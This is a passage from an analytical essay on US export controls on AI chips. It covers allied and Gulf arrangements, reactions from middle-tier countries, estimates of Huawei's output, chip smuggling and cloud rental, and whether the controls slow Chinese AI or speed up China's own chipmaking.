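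The closest legal model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which makes its promise of equal access depend on inspection. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and the treaty commits its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

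The nuclear precedent is imperfect. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, a bomb normally needs about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. No similar measurement can distinguish a chip used for translation from one used to plan an attack. Uranium also has to be physically moved, whereas a state could train a model, copy it and then leave the agreement. Losing its supply of chips would limit how widely the state could run the model, but would not take the model away.

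The politics also differ, because the two superpowers negotiated the nuclear treaty together, while O'Keefe's club would begin without China and later ask it to accept rules its rivals had written. The club would, however, share one of the treaty's flaws. The treaty permanently divides its members into five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else, and India has refused to sign for that reason.

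Conditional access could still partly meet China's demand. If the terms were public, the same for every state and open to China, access would depend on conduct rather than nationality. The United States would have to let Chinese laboratories buy its best chips once they passed inspection, and China would have to let foreigners inspect its data centres, but neither government has offered to do so.

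### Allies that restricted their own companies

The Netherlands and Japan, which had the most to withhold after the United States, both joined the controls on chipmaking machines in 2023, though neither named China as the target. Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher told parliament that March that the government wanted to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The Dutch licence requirement covered ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which rank just below its extreme ultraviolet machines. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July.

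Both had reasons of their own, but Washington had pressed them hard. Reuters reported in January 2020 that US officials had lobbied the Dutch since 2018 and had given Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with ASML's technology. In October 2023 the United States extended its own law to some older ASML machines that contained American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines a year later, but by then Washington had settled what most of the licensing decisions should be. ASML made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China, so the policy was expensive for the Dutch.

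### Middle-tier states and the Gulf

The AI Diffusion Rule annoyed governments that did not object to controls on China. It put ten European Union members in the top tier and left seventeen under quotas, although goods move freely within the EU's single market. On the day the rule was released, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about limits on selected member states, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". They objected to discrimination among friendly countries and did not ask for equal treatment of China.

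India also objected to its place in the middle tier. Its default quota of about 50,000 H100s would have covered the government's programme, which had lined up about 18,700 chips by January 2025. But an Indian industry association warned that the largest private data centres could face delays. In February 2025, Prime Minister Modi and President Trump agreed to draw up a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India.

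In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates AI supply chains. According to Ng and Chan, its signatories also include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines and Israel, and one consultant regards China's new AI organisation as Beijing's response to it. Washington had abandoned the quotas nine months before India joined, so membership did not free India from them. Membership does not guarantee chips either, as Singapore signed the group's founding declaration in December 2025 but was nonetheless on the US list of diversion risks eleven months later.

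The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia negotiated individually and got more computing power approved than the Diffusion Rule's default quota would have allowed. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the rest for American firms building there. The Commerce Department approved fewer in November 2025, authorising G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Even if each chip is counted at the rating of the older B200, each company's allowance is about 1.26 billion TPP, or about 1.6 times the default quota for a whole country.

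The conditions were about China and money. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024, and Humain's chief executive promised not to buy from Huawei. The Emirates agreed to align its security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. Only a rich country could meet such conditions, and very little in them concerns whether the models trained on the chips are safe, which is the condition O'Keefe cares about.

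### The five countries named in November 2026

Southeast Asian governments responded cautiously to the new licence requirement. Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that used its name to get round other countries' laws. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effects. Three days before the rule, Malaysia had announced that it was checking whether anyone had re-exported imported chips. In Ang's account, no government accuses the United States of discrimination.

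Some of this caution reflects a real problem. Indonesian officials who raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in the year found server racks with no processors in them. But governments may also keep quiet about a rule they think unfair because they fear US penalties. BIS says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and lists import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system among the possible consequences.

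Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. The rule gives no specific reason for it, as The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) points out. The newsletter suggests the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok, founded by China's ByteDance, plans to use a large data centre. Brazil and Indonesia had joined China's AI organisation in July, but BIS cites only the risk of diversion.

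President Lula's government said it was assessing the effects of the US rule restricting chip sales to Brazil, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, notes that the rule is not an embargo but could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and the private data centres it encourages through the Redata programme.

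## Do the controls slow Chinese AI or speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Supporters of the US controls predict that Chinese developers will have less compute than if Nvidia could sell to them freely. Critics predict that Chinese chipmakers will grow and catch up faster because the controls keep out their strongest competitor. Both can be right over different periods, because the controls cut off imported chips at once but a domestic industry needs years to replace them. Chinese developers will be short of compute until the extra chips China makes because of the controls make up for the imports it has lost. If that happens soon, the controls will have slowed Chinese AI only briefly and created a strong rival to Nvidia.

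### The industry's objections

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, was the best-known critic of the controls. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that "the export control was a failure" and that it had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to move faster. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, warned in July 2023 that "overly broad, ambiguous, and at times unilateral restrictions" could make its members less competitive and provoke Chinese retaliation.

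Part of this case is that sales to China help pay for American companies' research. Nvidia sold about $17 billion of products to China in the year to January 2025, more than the roughly $13 billion it spent on research. But its total revenue more than doubled that year, to about $130 billion, with the controls in force. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can find other buyers for most of what it cannot sell in China. The argument is stronger for American makers of chipmaking equipment, some of which have made more than a third of their sales in China and cannot easily find other buyers for their machines.

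The industry also worries that the controls will improve Huawei's software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Chinese developers who lose access to Nvidia chips have to learn Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Huawei can fix the faults they find, and CANN may eventually become good enough for buyers in other countries. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but the mechanism is plausible.

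Supporters reply that China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, before the United States put the company on its trade blacklist. The goal therefore predates the controls, but the controls may have made China pursue it faster. Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Despite years of state support for Chinese chips, companies such as Alibaba did not want to buy them while they could get better ones.

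### Market share and what it hides

Chinese suppliers held 41% of their home market in 2025, according to data from the market researcher IDC that Reuters reported in spring 2026. Critics often cite this figure. Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards sold in the country, and Huawei made about half of the Chinese cards. Card counts are a poor guide to computing power, however. The H20, which Nvidia could sell in China for part of that year, has only about a fifth of the rated power of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, measured by rated power. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes expectations of further gains.

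This is good evidence that the controls have given Chinese companies a market, but much weaker evidence that China can make the chips. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Much of the Chinese companies' market share in 2025 therefore came from chips whose main components were made abroad.

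### How much Huawei can make

Epoch's researchers estimated Huawei's output from the number of chips each of its memory sources could support. They put it at 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, against 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is far wider because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful. The researchers measured this in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's TPP by that of an Nvidia H100. On that measure, Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even if the rest of the Chinese industry matched Huawei, as it roughly did in IDC's count, China's output of computing power would be under a tenth of Nvidia's.

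The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. In Epoch's central estimate, Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 consist of:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with a slower kind of memory, which suits only some stages of running a model;
- 430,000 older 910Cs with foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025;
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory;
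- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory.

Only about one chip in six uses high-bandwidth memory made in China, and Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out this year. The one-in-six estimate may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was making this memory in volume by late November, although Huawei was shipping its own without naming a supplier.

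Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei's quoted price for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Epoch had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which the 950DT would match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. At $37,000, it offers about half the B300's memory speed per dollar.

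Manufacturing also limits Huawei's processors. Huawei depends on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, which cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei's 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei compensates by wiring many chips together, 384 in its current system and up to 8,192 in one planned for the end of 2026. That may help on some tasks, but Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how much.

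Epoch estimates that Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output, if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. On optimistic assumptions about memory factories, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

A rough calculation puts the crossover after 2030, even if Huawei would have made no chips without the controls. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and the other restricted destinations had brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese buyers had kept buying a fifth of Nvidia's output, they would have received about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, five times what Huawei will make. A fifth of the nearly 100 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028 would be close to 20 million, more than Huawei's optimistic figure for 2030.

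The calculation assumes that Beijing would have allowed the imports and that forecasts of Chinese manufacturing are about right. Such forecasts have been wrong before. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip that many in Washington had thought beyond China's reach. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet made working chips. Epoch assumes that such machines will not matter before 2030. If they did, that would be stronger evidence for the critics' case than any current production figure.

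Chinese chipmakers are also trying to catch up with an industry that is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a Chinese industry that doubled its output every year would still fall further behind.

### Smuggled chips and rented compute

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production records, about 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre,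 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China would have even less compute without smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's compute. The low end is fairly firm, because indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. The rest is inferred, undetected smuggling. An earlier report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cited evidence that smugglers had moved tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024, which is compatible with Epoch's range. China's trade records also show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports.

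If the median is right, perfect enforcement of the same rules would have left China with about two-thirds of the compute it had. Supporters can fairly say that the controls were never fully tested. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and on chip exports, and that the Commerce Department had stood in the way (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). But banning something valuable predictably leads to smuggling, so a government deciding whether to keep the controls should judge them by the enforcement it can realistically expect.

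By contrast, renting US cloud compute was mostly legal before November 2026, so it shows a gap in the rules themselves. Nobody knows how large that gap was. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The estimate starts with the roughly 16 million held by the main US cloud companies and allows for what American AI labs rent, so the upper figure is a ceiling rather than a best guess.

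ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply, including some rented capacity, at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague then added up workloads and estimated demand at about 2.8 million, but this involved a good deal of guesswork and came a day after the supply figure. Chinese companies were still badly short of compute if they rented only 670,000 H100-equivalents, but if they rented several million, the controls mostly moved their work to data centres abroad.

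### Chinese models and what their developers say

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the difference in compute might suggest. *US vs China*, an unsigned web page that draws on Stanford's 2026 report, puts the gap between the best models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in 2023. The fall is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 figures match gaps that an earlier Stanford report gave for separate tests of knowledge and coding, while the 2026 figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers. At Arena ratings of around 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, which means people prefer the American answer roughly 56% of the time. The comparison also predates the strongest American models of 2026.

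Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by three-quarters each year, as Amodei guesses, a developer seven months behind needs less than half the compute that the leader used. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and, if American companies' accusations are right, from American models' answers. A small gap between models is therefore compatible with a severe chip shortage, but it weakens the claim that the shortage gives the United States a long lead.

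Chinese developers say the shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In the technical report on its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less computing power in training. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders lowered expectations that January. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. Companies that want Beijing to approve imports have some reason to stress the shortage, but in its report DeepSeek admitted a specific technical weakness in its own product.

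There are also signs of the shift that Nvidia fears. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how Chinese chips have since begun to run popular models and train some. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Huawei's software has improved a great deal since the R2 attempt.

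### Beijing turns down American chips

Since mid-2025, the Chinese government has kept out some of the chips that the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to April 2025, before a US licence requirement stopped sales. After the US government allowed sales again that summer, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chips. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

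The H200 had a similar reception, although it is a much better chip. US officials approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 30% of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. But a Commerce official told Congress in July that "very few" had shipped. That month Beijing was planning to let leading companies buy a limited number of H200s, possibly under 200,000 in total, while protecting its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

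On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October, or about 90,000 chips at the roughly $27,000 each that Reuters had reported for the H200. Another 600,000 or so remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Since an H200 has the same processor as an H100, those chips alone equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

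Supporters of the controls can infer from this that selling chips to China does not keep it dependent on American technology, because Beijing will restrict imports to build its own industry even when its companies are short of compute. Critics can answer that Beijing became this determined only after Washington showed it could cut off supply, and that Nvidia may never recover the customers it lost. The events of 2026 fit both accounts, but they do show that lifting US controls would not by itself restore the old market, and that part of China's shortage is now Beijing's choice.

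Two days after Kress spoke, Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, summarised a report by The Information. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, and two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections. The Commerce Department says its January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants.

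If the account is right, the H200 approvals are poor evidence that officials can separate safe buyers from dangerous ones. Supporters of the controls see this as an administrative failure that a stricter government could correct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* illustrates their concern by estimating that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Critics can point out that the approvals changed little because Beijing blocked most of the chips.

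### Figures that would decide between the predictions

The most useful number would be China's yearly output of AI chips in H100-equivalents, counting only chips whose processors and memory both come from Chinese factories. Epoch's model implies about 1 million from Huawei in 2028. Output of 5 million would make the critics' timetable look much more plausible, while output that stayed near 1 million would mean the controls on equipment and memory were achieving most of what their supporters hoped.

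Supporters of the controls also need a reliable figure for how much compute Chinese customers rent. Cloud companies do not publish this, but licence applications under the November rule may give the US government its first good count. If rented capacity fell sharply during 2027 and the gap between Chinese and American models then widened, that would be the clearest evidence yet that restricting compute slows Chinese AI.

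Buyers' free choices are the best test of the fear about lost customers. Sellers' requests to ship 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies still want Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Sales of Ascend chips in countries where Nvidia can also sell, such as Saudi Arabia, would show whether Huawei can compete without a protected market.
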